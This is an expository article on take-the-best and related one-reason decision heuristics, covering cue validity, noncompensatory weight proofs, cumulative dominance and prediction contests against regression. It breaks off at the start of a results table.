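# Take-the-best and other one-reason decision rules: when ignoring information beats weighing it

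## How one-reason and weighing strategies work

Take-the-best (TTB) is a rule for judging which of two options scores higher on something the judge cannot look up, such as the population of a city or the creditworthiness of a loan applicant. The judge goes through the available facts one at a time, the most reliable first, stops at the first one that tells the options apart, and decides on that fact alone. *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) gave the rule its standard form and called the general approach one-reason decision making. Decision analysts have usually recommended collecting every relevant fact, weighting each by its importance and adding up the results. TTB attracted attention because it got about as many pairs right as multiple regression, a statistical method that fits a weight to every fact, when both were used to judge which of two German cities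 had more people.

### Search, stopping and decision

Psychologists use the word "cue" for a fact that helps predict which option scores higher, though they usually say "attribute" when the options are products or gambles. In most studies of take-the-best (TTB), the cues are yes/no questions, and a "yes" answer, called a positive value, tends to go with the higher score.

Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues (2008), in *One-Reason Decision Making*, break take-the-best down into three rules. The search rule is to look up both options' values on the most valid cue not yet tried. The stopping rule is to end the search if one option has a positive value on that cue and the other does not, and otherwise to try the next cue. The decision rule is to choose the option with the positive value. Someone who runs out of cues guesses.

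Gigerenzer and Goldstein had in mind people who retrieve cues from memory and don't remember all of them. Their 1996 rule ends the search when a cue is a "yes" for one option and a "don't know" for the other, but not when it is a "no" for one and a "don't know" for the other. An earlier version, from 1991, stopped the search only when a cue was a definite yes for one option and a definite no for the other, which could lead the same person to judge a larger than b, b larger than c, and c larger than a. The 1996 rule cannot produce such a circle. It also begins with a recognition step, in which someone who has heard of only one of two cities picks that city without checking any cue. This step plays no role when the person recognizes both options.

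Gigerenzer and Goldstein also described two relatives of TTB that differ from it only in the search rule. With the Minimalist rule, people try the cues in random order. With Take The Last, they start with the cue that settled the previous problem. Both rules require knowing only which way each cue points, not how the cues rank.

TTB does need a ranking, and the ranking is by cue validity:

v = R / (R + W)

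A cue's validity is R/(R + W), where R is the number of pairs in which the cue favours the right option and W is the number in which it favours the wrong one. Neither count includes pairs in which both options have the same cue value. For example, the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants form 3,403 pairs. In about 1,020 of those pairs, only one city has a soccer team in the top league. The city with the team is larger in 87% of them, so the validity of the soccer cue is .87.

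The share of all pairs that a cue separates is its discrimination rate, which for the soccer cue is .30. If a share x of N options has a positive value and a share y a negative one, the rate is

d = 2xy / (1 − 1/N)

A cue can have a high validity but a low discrimination rate. Being the national capital has a validity of 1.00, because Berlin is also the largest city, but it separates only the 82 pairs that include Berlin, a discrimination rate of .02. Someone using TTB would check it first every time and almost always have to go on to the next cue. The ranking also ignores overlap between cues. A person reaches a low-ranked cue only after every higher-ranked cue has failed to separate the pair, but the cue's validity is an average over all the pairs it separates, including the many that a higher-ranked cue would already have settled.

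One-reason rules are usually compared with the weighted-additive strategy (WADD). The decider multiplies each of an option's cue values by that cue's weight, adds up the products and chooses the option with the higher total. When the task is to predict something, cue validities can serve as the weights. Tallying is WADD without the weights. The decider counts the positive cues for each option and chooses the option with more of them. With graded values such as sums of money, the same idea is called equal weighting, and the decider adds up the raw values.

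WADD and tallying are compensatory, meaning that several weaker cues together can outweigh a stronger one. TTB is noncompensatory, since no later cue can reverse the decision made on the first cue that separates the options. To use tallying, a person has to know beforehand only the direction of each cue. TTB also requires the order of the cues, and WADD requires a numerical weight for each cue.

### A pair of cities on which the strategies disagree

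Essen and Bremen illustrate the difference. The table lists, in order of validity, four of the cues that Gigerenzer and Goldstein compiled, with a third city for comparison.

| Cue | Validity | Discrimination rate | Essen | Bremen | Leipzig |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former exposition site | .91 | .25 | yes | no | yes |
| Top-league soccer team | .87 | .30 | no | yes | no |
| On the Intercity rail line | .78 | .38 | yes | yes | yes |
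| State capital | .77 | .30 | no | yes | no |
| Population | | | 626,973 | 551,219 | 511,079 |

Someone using TTB asks whether each city was once an exposition site. Essen was and Bremen was not, so they answer Essen after looking up two of eight possible values. Someone using tallying finds two positive cues for Essen and three for Bremen, and answers Bremen. WADD also leads to Bremen, with .87 + .78 + .77 = 2.42 against .91 + .78 = 1.69 for Essen. A validity of .50 is no better than a coin toss, so it arguably should get no weight. Subtracting .50 from each validity still favours Bremen, by .92 to .69.

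Essen is the larger city, so TTB is right here and both WADD and tallying are wrong. But Leipzig has the same four values as Essen and is smaller than Bremen, so the results are reversed for Leipzig and Bremen. The strategies can therefore only be compared over a whole set of pairs.

The result in this example also depends partly on which cues were chosen. Gigerenzer and Goldstein's full list has nine, and when all nine are used, Essen wins under TTB, tallying and WADD. Strategies that work in very different ways often give the same answer, which makes it hard to tell from someone's choices alone which strategy they used.

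### Inference and choice between gambles

The city problem is an inference task. It has a true answer that the cues predict imperfectly, and a strategy is good if its answers are often right. In much of the research on TTB, people instead choose between gambles. The two literatures use the same terms, which makes it easy to miss how different the tasks are.

In a typical gamble study, the options are columns in a table and the possible outcomes are rows. Each cell shows what a gamble pays if that outcome occurs, and the table also gives the probability of each outcome. For example, Lieder, Krueger and Griffiths (2017), in *An automatic method for discovering rational heuristics for risky choice*, had people choose among seven gambles with four possible outcomes, where a bin of 100 coloured balls determined which outcome occurred. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection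 in Decision Making*, had pointed out that such a table is comparable to a choice among products when every gamble has the same outcome probabilities, because the probabilities then work as attribute weights. A probability of .25 could equally be the importance of an attribute such as price.

For gambles, WADD multiplies each payoff by its probability and adds the results, which gives the gamble's expected value, the average it would pay over many draws. TTB compares all the gambles on the most probable outcome only and picks the one that pays most there. If the best gambles tie, TTB moves to the next most probable outcome, but this hardly ever happens. The task in *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* (Krueger, Callaway and colleagues, 2022) had about a thousand possible payoffs, so two gambles almost never paid the same. The most probable outcome therefore almost always decides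 the choice, whereas with yes/no cues ties are normal and the deciding cue changes from one pair of cities to the next.

The standard for a good choice also differs between gambles and inference problems. Researchers who study gambles usually judge a choice by its expected value, which is exactly what WADD calculates, so TTB can match WADD but never beat it unless the effort of choosing also counts. In an inference problem, WADD is only one way of guessing a fact, so TTB can be right more often.

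How much TTB gives up depends on two properties of a gamble table, dispersion and stakes. Dispersion is how unequal the outcome probabilities are, so it is high when one outcome is much more likely than the rest. In Lieder and colleagues' high-dispersion problems, the most likely outcome had a probability between .85 and .97. In their low-dispersion problems, all four probabilities lay between .1 and .4. Stakes are the spread of the possible payoffs, which determines how much a good choice can gain over a bad one. Payoffs ran from 1 cent to 25 cents in their low-stakes problems and from 1 cent to $9.99 in their high-stakes problems. The following invented table has two gambles and two alternative sets of probabilities.

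| Ball drawn | Probability, low dispersion | Probability, high dispersion | Gamble A pays | Gamble B pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | .40 | .91 | $8 | $5 |
| Blue | .20 | .03 | $2 | $7 |
| Green | .20 | .03 | $3 | $6 |
| White | .20 | .03 | $4 | $8 |
| Expected value of A | $5.00 | $7.55 | | |
| Expected value of B | $6.20 | $5.18 | | |

Red is the most probable colour in both cases, so TTB chooses gamble A in both. A has the higher expected value when dispersion is high, but its expected value is $1.20 lower than B's when dispersion is low. Equal weighting always chooses B because B's payoffs add up to more than A's whatever the probabilities. When dispersion is high, that choice has an expected value $2.37 lower than A's.

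### Three reasons to leave information out

With high dispersion, the blue, green and white payoffs could not have changed the choice. A's lead of $3 on red is worth .91 × $3 = $2.73 in expected value. The other three colours have a combined probability of .09, so even if they all paid $9.99 under B and one cent under A, B would make up only about 90 cents. A person who knows the range of payoffs can therefore stop after the red row and lose nothing. The same can happen with cues when their weights fall so steeply that the later ones together cannot outweigh an earlier one.

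With low dispersion the lead on red is worth only $1.20, and the remaining colours can overturn it, as they do in the table. In their model of the task, Lieder and colleagues set the cost of looking at one payoff at about 3 cents, to roughly match how many payoffs their participants opened. Looking at the six payoffs below the red row therefore costs 18 cents. This is worthwhile if the table is in dollars, because it leads the decider to switch to a gamble worth $1.20 more. If the table is in cents, the switch gains only 1.2 cents, which is less than the cost of looking. The decider cannot know the gain in advance and has to go by what further looking brings on average.

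The third reason is estimation error, which does not arise in the gamble table because the probabilities are given. In an inference problem, someone has to learn from past cases how much each cue is worth, and a limited number of cases contains accidents that will not recur. A strategy with many weights to fit can pick up more of those accidents and then do worse on new cases than a cruder one. Gigerenzer and colleagues call this overfitting. By their definition, a model overfits if some other model does no better on the cases used for fitting but does better on new ones. Using more information can then make inferences less accurate, even when the information is free and there is unlimited time to use it.

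Volz and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Cognitive Processes in Decisions Under Risk are not the Same*, distinguish the two tasks in much the same way. They use the economist Frank Knight's terms: risk, where the decider knows all the options, consequences and probabilities, and uncertainty, where some of these are unknown or have to be estimated from small samples. Simple rules are of little value under risk, they write, unless the computations become too difficult. That is fair for accuracy, but simple rules also save the effort of looking up and calculating, and even an easy sum may not be worth the effort when the payoffs are in cents. Gamble experiments can show whether people skip payoffs that are irrelevant or not worth the trouble, but they cannot show that weighing adds error, because the experimenter has already supplied the weights.

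### Older roots and two standards of rationality

The two ideas in TTB, stopping early and going strictly by importance, are older than the rule. Stopping early comes from Herbert Simon, who argued in the 1950s that people lack the time, knowledge and computing power to find the best option and therefore settle for one that is good enough. In satisficing, as Simon called this, the decider examines the options one by one and takes the first that meets a set standard. TTB stops the search through cues early, rather than the search through options.

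Under the lexicographic rule, the decider picks the option that is best on the most important attribute and consults the next attribute only to break a tie. The rule is named after the way a dictionary orders words, by the first letter and then by the second only where the first is the same. In gamble studies it is the same as TTB. Decision theorists knew the rule long before 1996 and mostly thought little of it. In their textbook on decisions with several objectives, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa judged it "naively simple" and expected it to fail most tests of reasonableness. Gigerenzer and Goldstein noted that the textbook reported no such test, and then ran one.

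Researchers disagree about the standard by which to judge TTB. Classical theories of rational choice ask whether a person's choices are consistent, for example whether someone who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c. Research on TTB mostly uses two other standards. Ecological rationality is the fit between a strategy and the structure of its environment. It descends from Simon's view that behaviour depends on both the mind's limits and the structure of the task. By this standard, nobody can call TTB rational or irrational in general, only in particular environments, depending on whether it does at least as well as its rivals there. Resource rationality, as Krueger and colleagues define it, is the best possible trade-off between the quality of a decision and the amount of computation it takes. By this standard, a person who uses TTB on the low-dispersion table in cents does better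 than one who works out both expected values, despite ending up with the inferior gamble.

The standards can yield the same verdict through different methods. Gigerenzer and colleagues stress that TTB's stopping rule does not calculate when the drawbacks of further search would outweigh its benefits. Krueger and colleagues set out to compute the strategy that best balances the two in each environment.

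## Proofs: when weighing more cues cannot change the choice

In the gamble table with high dispersion, the payoffs below the red row could not have changed the choice. Mathematicians and psychologists have worked out when this holds in general, so that someone who stops at the first cue that separates two options must make the same choice as someone who weighs every cue. This depends on how steeply the weights fall and on which options the person is comparing.

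### Weights that fall steeply

The best-known result goes back to a 1999 book chapter by Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage, and Martignon and Hoffrage (2002), in *Fast, frugal and fit*, took it up again in an overview of rules for comparing pairs. It applies to yes/no cues, scored 1 for a "yes" and 0 for a "no". List the cues from the largest weight to the smallest. The weights are noncompensatory if each one is larger than the sum of all the weights after it:

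w1 > w2 + w3 + … + wk,  w2 > w3 + … + wk,  and so on down to the last pair.

The weights 8, 4, 2, 1 pass this test because 8 is more than 4 + 2 + 1, 4 is more than 2 + 1, and 2 is more than 1. The weights 4, 3, 2, 1 fail at the first step because 4 is less than 3 + 2 + 1.

Suppose two people compare options A and B, one with TTB and the other with WADD, and both rank the cues in the same order. For each cue, subtract B's value from A's, which gives 1, 0 or −1. Using WADD then amounts to multiplying each difference by its weight, adding up, and choosing A if the total is above zero. Cues on which the options agree have a difference of 0, so everything before the first separating cue drops out of the sum. Call that cue i, and let A be the option with the positive value on it. The TTB user stops there and chooses A. The WADD user has a total of wi so far and carries on. The worst that can happen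 to A is that B has the positive value on every later cue, which leaves

wi − (the sum of all weights after wi).

If the weights are noncompensatory, this is still above zero, and the WADD user also chooses A. If no cue separates the options, the total is zero and both people guess.

The condition is also nearly necessary. If any weight is smaller than the sum of those after it, the two people choose differently when A has a "yes" on that cue only and B has a "yes" on all the later ones. Fewer cues can be enough. With weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, an option with only the first cue scores 4, and one with only the second and third scores 5.

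Even when the weights fail the test, TTB and WADD can lead to the same choice on most pairs. Four yes/no cues allow 16 profiles (lists of cue values), which form 120 pairs. With weights 8, 4, 2, 1, which pass the test, the two rules lead to the same choice on all 120. With weights 4, 3, 2, 1, which fail it, they lead to the same choice on 112. Of the remaining eight pairs, WADD ties on five and favours the option TTB rejects on three.

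The proof relies on the fact that two yes/no values can never differ by more than 1. With graded values, large deficits on later cues can outweigh a tiny lead on the first. Nobandegani and Shultz (2019), in *Toward a Formal Science of Heuristics*, proved that on a whole-number scale from 0 to θ, weighing the remaining cues cannot change TTB's choice if each weight is less than 1/(1 + θ) of the one before. On a scale from 0 to 9, each weight would have to be less than a tenth of the previous one. This condition is even harder to meet for gambles, because payoffs in cents make a very fine scale. If red has a probability of .91 and payoffs range from one cent to $9.99, a gamble needs a lead of about 99 cents on red to ensure that the other rows cannot reverse the choice.

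People may also treat cues as noncompensatory because they judge importance only roughly. Dubois, Fargier and Bonnefon (2008), in *On the Qualitative Comparison of Decisions Having Positive and Negative Features*, studied decision makers who sort pros and cons into a few levels of importance, where anything on a lower level is negligible next to anything on a higher one. Their most refined rule works down from the top level, cancels pros against cons of equal strength and counts what remains. TTB is the special case in which each level holds a single cue. Their result helps explain why a person might decide this way without numerical weights, though it assumes that lower levels are negligible.

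### Weights for cues of known validity

An inference problem does not come with weights, and raw validities are a poor substitute. A cue that is right more often than wrong has a validity above .50, so the validities of the second and third cues always add up to more than 1, while the first cue's validity cannot exceed 1. With three or more cues, raw validities therefore always fail the test. Nobandegani and Shultz's theorems set the weights equal to the validities and require each to be less than half of the one before. The second cue's validity would then be below .50, so that cue would be wrong more often than right. The theorems hold for weights in general, but they cannot apply to real validities.

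Probability theory supplies a better scale. When a cue with a validity of .8 separates two options, it points to the right one four times for every time it points to the wrong one. The odds in favour of the option it points to are therefore 4 to 1, and in general they are v/(1 − v). Now suppose the cues are conditionally independent, meaning that once it is settled which option really scores higher, whether one cue gets the pair right has no bearing on whether another does. The odds from separate cues then multiply. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the right weight for a cue is

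ln(v/(1 − v)).

Lee and Zhang (2012), in *Evaluating the coherence of Take-the-best in structured environments*, use these log-odds to add up evidence about pairs of cities. The resulting rule is naive Bayes, called "naive" because it treats the cues as independent whether or not they are. Katsikopoulos and Martignon (2006), in *Naïve heuristics for paired comparisons*, showed that the rule is optimal when this assumption holds. They used this result to show that, under the same assumption, TTB is optimal when the log-odds weights are noncompensatory, and tallying is optimal when, for example, all cues are equally valid and so get the same weight.

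The following two invented sets of cues fall on either side of the line.

| | Validity, set 1 | Odds | Weight | Validity, set 2 | Odds | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cue | .90 | 9.00 | 2.20 | .80 | 4.00 | 1.39 |
| Second cue | .70 | 2.33 | 0.85 | .75 | 3.00 | 1.10 |
| Third cue | .60 | 1.50 | 0.41 | .70 | 2.33 | 0.85 |

In set 1, the second and third cues have a combined weight of about 1.25, well below the first cue's 2.20. Even if both contradict the first cue, the option it favours has a 72% chance of being right. In set 2, the later cues have a combined weight of 1.95, against 1.39 for the first. If both contradict the first cue, the option it favours has only a 36% chance of being right, but someone using TTB would still choose it. To outweigh cues with validities of .75 and .70 combined, the first cue would need a validity above .875.

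The German cities do not meet this condition. The validities that Lee and Zhang list correspond to weights of 2.31 for being a former exposition site, 1.95 for having a top-league soccer team and 1.25 for being on the Intercity line, so the second and third together can outweigh the first. Yet TTB and naive Bayes were each right on 74.0% of all pairs. Lee and Zhang also compiled cues for Italian, American and British cities, and the two rules' accuracies never differed by more than 0.7 percentage points.

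Rules can be equally accurate without agreeing on every pair, so Lee and Zhang also calculated how likely it was that further search would reverse a decision. For Stuttgart and Paderborn, the first cue that separates the cities is being a former exposition site, which favours Stuttgart. Lee and Zhang used the validities and discrimination rates of the remaining cues to project what the final evidence might be. The chance of a reversal was still above 5% after the exposition cue, and fell below 5% after one more cue, the soccer team.

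That projection was too pessimistic because it assumed that later cues were as likely to contradict the first as to support it. In more than 90% of the pairs that the exposition cue separates, the other cues together favour the same city. When Lee and Zhang built in such agreement, stopping at the first separating cue met the 5% standard for every pair of Italian cities, and the results for German cities were very similar. Valid cues should agree somewhat, since each tends to point to the right option. If they agree more than that, they partly repeat each other, and adding up their log-odds counts some evidence twice.

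### Options that are ahead on the running total

Weights such as 4, 3, 2, 1 do so little harm because most pairs of options are easy to decide. The easiest are those with simple dominance, where one option is at least as good as the other on every cue and better on at least one. TTB, tallying and WADD all lead to the dominant option, provided that the decider knows whether each cue counts for or against an option.

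A weaker relation, cumulative dominance, is much more common. Baucells Alibés, Carrasco López and Hogarth (2006), in *Cumulative Dominance and Heuristic Performance in Binary Multi-Attribute Choice*, used it to explain why lexicographic rules do well. The decider has to know the order of the weights but not their sizes. Add up each option's cue values one at a time, in order of importance, and compare the running totals. One option cumulatively dominates the other if its running total is never behind and is ahead at least once. Take A = (1, 0, 1, 0) and B = (0, 1, 0, 0):

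| Cue | A | B | A's running total | B's running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

A does not simply dominate B, because B is better on the second cue. But A's running total is never behind B's, so A scores higher under any weights that decrease from left to right. A's weighted sum exceeds B's by w1 − w2 + w3. Since w1 is at least as large as w2, this difference is at least w3, which is positive. For example, with the compensatory weights 4, 3, 2, 1, A scores 6 and B scores 3.

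The general proof rewrites the weighted sum. If Ds is A's lead in the running total after cue s, the difference between the two options' weighted sums equals

(w1 − w2)D1 + (w2 − w3)D2 + … + (wk−1 − wk)Dk−1 + wkDk.

Every bracket is zero or positive because the weights never increase, and every lead is zero or positive if A cumulatively dominates, so the sum cannot be negative. Şimşek (2013), in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, illustrates the idea with coins. A pile of 6 one-dollar coins, 4 fifty-cent coins and 2 ten-cent coins is worth more than a pile of 3, 5 and 1. The second pile has one more fifty-cent coin, but the first has three more dollar coins, which more than make up for it.

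TTB picks the right option in these cases. The running totals are equal until the first separating cue, where the option with the positive value goes ahead. The other option is then behind, so it cannot be cumulatively dominant. If either option is dominant, it must therefore be the one that TTB selects. This argument does not require noncompensatory weights.

The reverse also holds. If A falls behind B at some cue r, then equal weights on the first r cues and no weight on the rest would make B better. So someone who knows only the order of the weights can be sure that A is at least as good as B exactly when A cumulatively dominates B.

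Of the 120 pairs that four yes/no cues allow, 65 contain a simply dominant option and 110 a cumulatively dominant one. As long as the weights are in the right order, whatever their sizes, TTB can go wrong on only the remaining ten. The gap between the two kinds of dominance widens with more cues. With ten cues whose values are coin flips, the chance that one option simply dominates the other is about 11%, while the chance that one option's running total never falls below the other's is about 67%. Baucells Alibés and colleagues found that the chance of cumulative dominance comes very close to 1 when most cue values are positive or when an option that is good on one cue tends to be good on others. They did not work out the case in which strength on one cue goes with weakness on another, where trade-offs would be hardest.

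They also limit the loss from a wrong choice. Suppose there are k cues whose weights add up to 1, and one option's running total of cue values is at least as high as the other's up to cue r but no further. TTB selects that option. It can fall short only on the remaining k − r cues, and because these have the smallest weights, the loss is at most (k − r)/k. For (1, 0, 0) against (0, 1, 1), that limit is one third, which is the actual loss if all three weights are equal. Tallying would choose the second option, and if nearly all the weight were on the first cue, the loss would be close to 1.

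### How common these conditions are

Martignon and Hoffrage had searched 20 real data sets for noncompensatory weights and found them, in the same order that TTB would use, in three. Şimşek used 51 data sets from fields such as biology, economics, medicine and sports, with 12 to 601 objects to compare and 3 to 21 cues. For each data set, Şimşek fitted a linear rule (WADD with weights from a regression designed to limit overfitting) using objects other than those to be compared. Şimşek ran each analysis twice, once with the original cue values and once with numerical cues split at the median into high and low. The table gives averages over the data sets.

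| | Original values | Yes/no values |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with simple dominance | 25% | 51% |
| Pairs with cumulative dominance | 58% | 87% |
| Fitted rules with noncompensatory weights | | 17% |
| Pairs on which the first separating cue and the linear rule gave the same choice | 83% | 93% |

The dominance figures include pairs whose cue values are identical, where every decision is a guess. Even so, the last two rows differ sharply. Noncompensatory weights were rare, appearing in fewer than 1% of the fitted rules in 32 of the 51 data sets, yet the first separating cue almost always favored the same option as the full weighted sum. In the median data set, deciding on that cue was 96% as accurate as the linear rule with the original values and almost exactly as accurate with yes/no values. The single-cue rule did worse in some data sets, and in the worst one with original values it was only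 about half as accurate as the linear rule.

These figures slightly overstate the case for TTB. Şimşek's single-cue rule ordered cues by their weights in the linear rule, whereas TTB orders them by validity, and the two orders can differ when cues overlap. Splitting numerical cues at the median also discards information the linear rule could have used. The linear rule's average accuracy fell from 79% to 74% after the split, so part of the improvement in agreement comes from making that rule cruder.

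### Where a single cue gives the wrong answer

With three cues, weighing all of them can change the choice for only one pair of profiles, (1, 0, 0) against (0, 1, 1). Hogarth and Karelaia (2003), in *"Take-the-Best" and other simple strategies*, compared several rules on all 28 pairs that three yes/no cues allow, assuming that the true answer is an exact weighted sum of the cues.

| Rule | Noncompensatory weights | Compensatory weights |
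|---|---|---|
| TTB | 100% | 96% |
| Tallying, guessing on ties | 86% | 89% |
| Tallying, with TTB to break ties | 96% | 100% |
| Choose a simply dominant option, otherwise guess | 84% | 84% |

With three cues and compensatory weights, TTB gets the one difficult pair wrong. Tallying gets it right but ties on six others. Combining the two methods removes both faults, and the combination is never wrong. With four cues and the most compensatory weights, TTB was right on 94% of pairs and the combination on 98%. Hogarth and Karelaia reached a similar conclusion for choices among many options in *Simple Models for Multiattribute Choice with Many Alternatives* (2005). Katsikopoulos, in *Why Do Simple Heuristics Perform Well in Choices with Binary Attributes?* (2013), offered a theory of why each method is right where the other is wrong or does not apply.

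These percentages assume that every pair of profiles is equally common, which no real environment guarantees. Hogarth and Karelaia constructed a set of 16 options, two with the profile (1, 0, 0) and six with (0, 1, 1). The difficult pair occurs 12 times in that set, and TTB's accuracy under compensatory weights fell to 80%. The difficult pair never occurred in three of the four real data sets with three cues. But in a data set on land rents with four cues, TTB's expected accuracy was 96% with noncompensatory weights and 79% with the most compensatory ones.

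Katsikopoulos and Martignon found that when cues are dependent and there are about as many cues and options as a person could handle, TTB tends to be more accurate than tallying. But they also showed that tallying and the Minimalist rule, which tries cues in random order, can each be more accurate than TTB. When cues are independent, however, both TTB and tallying are more accurate than Minimalist.

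### What the proofs take for granted

If TTB always makes the same choice as WADD, it also makes the same mistakes, and its only advantage is that it takes less searching and calculating. Martignon and Hoffrage define optimality by how well a rule fits data that are already known, and some researchers have concluded that the conditions in these proofs are irrelevant to predicting new cases. Şimşek disagrees because the proofs hold for any linear rule, however its weights were chosen. This seems right, since if the weights are noncompensatory, a single-cue rule with the same cue order will match the linear rule on new options as well as old ones. But TTB can predict better than WADD only where the two rules choose differently, and the proofs don't cover those cases.

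The proofs also assume that the decider knows the cue order, but in practice people have to learn it from a limited number of cases. Hogarth and Karelaia compared the six possible orders of three cues. With noncompensatory weights, TTB is right on all 28 pairs if the order is correct, 26 if the second and third cues are swapped, 24 if the first two are swapped, and 20 if the whole order is reversed. Someone who only checks for simple dominance and otherwise guesses can expect to get 23.5 right. Getting the first cue right therefore matters most, and a person who has no idea of the order would do better to use tallying.

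Finally, these proofs assume that the true answer is exactly a weighted sum of the cues. A city's population depends on much else besides its soccer team and railway line. When Hogarth and Karelaia moved from theoretical predictions to the actual outcomes in 20 data sets, the accuracy of both TTB and the combined rule fell by about 20 percentage points. About two-thirds of the pairs in those data sets had a simply dominant option or identical cue values, so all the rules were bound to perform equally well on them. Nobandegani and Shultz proved a guarantee for any amount of random noise, but it is only that TTB with noncompensatory weights does no worse than a coin toss.

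Davis-Stober, Dana and Budescu (2010), in *Why recognition is rational*, looked for conditions under which giving a single predictor too much weight is a minimax strategy, one that makes the worst possible outcome as good as it can be. A finding of this kind can favour a single cue even when the others are informative, because it does not require that cue to make the same choices as WADD.

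## Prediction contests on real data

When TTB and WADD lead to different choices, the proofs don't establish which is right more often. Researchers test this by running contests on data sets with known answers, such as city populations or house prices, and counting how many pairs each rule gets right.

### How a contest works

Gigerenzer and colleagues used homelessness in 50 US cities as their example. The data give each city's homelessness rate and six cues. The most valid cue, at .90, is whether the city has rent control. The other five are numbers, such as the unemployment rate, which the researchers turned into yes/no cues by splitting them at the median. They drew half of the cities at random as a training set and used the 300 pairs these cities form to set the cue order for TTB and the direction of each cue for tallying. They also used the training cities to fit the cue weights for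 multiple regression. They then applied all the rules to pairs from the other 25 cities.

Los Angeles and New York have rent control and Chicago does not, so someone using take-the-best would judge that both have a higher homelessness rate than Chicago. Los Angeles did, with 10,526 homeless people per million inhabitants to Chicago's 6,618, but New York had only 5,024. Tallying also wrongly ranks New York above Chicago, because New York has five positive cues and Chicago has four.

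A rule's accuracy on the training half measures how well it fits known data, and its accuracy on the other half measures how well it predicts. A method with many adjustable weights can overfit, coming first on the training half but doing worse than a simpler method on the other half. Someone using past cases to judge a new one needs a rule that predicts well.

### The German cities and the contest on 20 problems

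The 1996 contest that made TTB known tested only fitting. Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated people who recognized anywhere from none to all of the 83 German cities and knew anywhere from none to all of the cue values of the cities they recognized. For each combination, 500 simulated people each judged all 3,403 pairs. On average, TTB and WADD with validities as weights were each right on 65.8% of pairs, regression on 65.7%, and tallying on 65.6%. The simulated people using TTB looked up an average of 5.9 of the 20 available cue values, counting recognition as a tenth cue for each city.

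Two other adding rules did worse, at about 62%. They subtracted points for negative cue values, and since most cities have more negative values than positive ones, a recognized city often scored lower than one the person had never heard of. The gap disappeared when Gigerenzer and Goldstein made these rules choose a recognized city over an unrecognized one, as TTB does. TTB's advantage over these rules therefore came from its recognition step, not from stopping at one cue.

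Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested every rule in this contest on the same cities they had used to set it up. They calculated the cue validities from all 83 cities and fitted the regression to the actual populations. The result shows that TTB can summarize a known data set about as well as regression, but not how well either would predict the populations of new cities.

In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested prediction on 20 problems, including the German cities. The data sets had 11 to 395 objects and 3 to 19 cues, and the rules predicted such things as professors' salaries, ozone levels, obesity at age 18 and dropout rates in Chicago high schools. *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart* (Todd and Gigerenzer, 2000) gives the averages over all 20 problems. In *Reproducing Results* (2021), Czerlinski, writing as Whitmore, reran the contest for the German cities alone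 with 200 random splits.

| Rule | Cues used, 20 problems | Fitting, 20 problems | Prediction, 20 problems | Fitting, cities | Prediction, cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% | 75.2% | 70.8% |
| TTB | 2.4 | 75% | 71% | 74.9% | 71.0% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% | 73.6% | 70.2% |
| Minimalist (random cue order) | 2.2 | 69% | 65% | 70.4% | 67.0% |

Regression fitted the training data best, but its accuracy fell by nine percentage points on new data, while take-the-best's fell by four. On the new data, take-the-best was three points more accurate than regression and two points more accurate than tallying, and it used less than a third of the cues.

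TTB's lead on the German cities is only 0.2 points, too small to mean much. CRAN's *Comparing the performance of simple heuristics using the Heuristica R package*, a demonstration of the software that Whitmore used, found that the rules ranked in the same order in fitting and prediction on the city data. On high-school dropout rates, TTB and tallying overtook regression in prediction. Results therefore differ greatly between the 20 problems, which the average does not show.

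### Objections to the 20 problems

One objection is that the data sets were small. Collins, reviewing *Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart*, the book that contains the contest, notes that only two of them had more than 100 objects and many had between 10 and 30. With 20 objects, a regression has ten to learn from and may have to fit nearly as many weights. Regression did relatively worse when there were few objects per cue. Defenders of TTB can fairly reply that people must often judge from a few cases, but the result does not carry over to problems with plenty of data.

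Another objection is that converting numbers to yes/no cues by splitting them at the median handicaps regression more than TTB. Collins reports that both methods scored 76% on new data when the researchers gave them the original numbers. Both improved, but regression improved much more, so TTB's three-point lead came from the conversion. TTB still matched regression with far fewer cues, and it used only which of two numbers was larger, not how much larger.

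Whitmore mentions a smaller handicap. The 1999 regressions included an intercept, a constant added to every estimate. The intercept cancels out when two estimates are compared, so fitting it wastes some of the information in the training data.

The results also depend on which method take-the-best is compared with. The researchers used multiple regression to estimate each object's score, then compared the two estimates. That regression is fitted to predict scores accurately, but the contest counts correct choices between pairs. Just before publication, Gigerenzer and Goldstein learned that regression did slightly better on the German cities when fitted to their population ranks. Later contests mostly used logistic regression fitted directly to pairs, which suits the task better.

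### Stronger rivals

In 1999, Laura Martignon and Kathryn Laskey tested naive Bayes and a Bayesian network, two methods from probability theory, on the same 20 problems. The network, which estimates from the data how the cues depend on each other, took days of computing time. Gigerenzer and colleagues report that the network predicted best, TTB came within three percentage points of it, and naive Bayes fell in between. Since TTB was wrong on about 29% of pairs, a three-point lead means that the network made roughly a tenth fewer errors than TTB.

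Chater, Oaksford and colleagues (2003), in *Fast, frugal, and rational*, compared take-the-best with three kinds of model that psychologists use to explain learning: neural networks, models that judge a new case by its similarity to remembered ones, and decision trees. Take-the-best did well, but not noticeably better than the others. They argued that this removed one reason to think people use take-the-best, since other mental processes would serve them equally well. In any case, accuracy contests cannot settle which process people use.

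In 2006, Henry Brighton tested the effect of sample size by varying how many objects the methods could learn from. According to *Simple trees in complex forests* (Schulz and colleagues, 2016), Gigerenzer and Brighton found in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009) that take-the-best outperformed regression, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers across many data sets. Nearest-neighbour classifiers copy the answer from the most similar known cases.

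The largest contests since then suggest that TTB is usually close to the best method but seldom ahead on average. Şimşek and Buckmann (2015), in *Learning From Small Samples*, used 63 data sets with 13 to 601 objects each, from fields as different as ecology, sport and transport. They kept numerical cues as numbers. They trained every method on half of the objects in a data set and tested it on all pairs formed by the other half, with these average results:

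| Method | Correct on new pairs |
|---|---|
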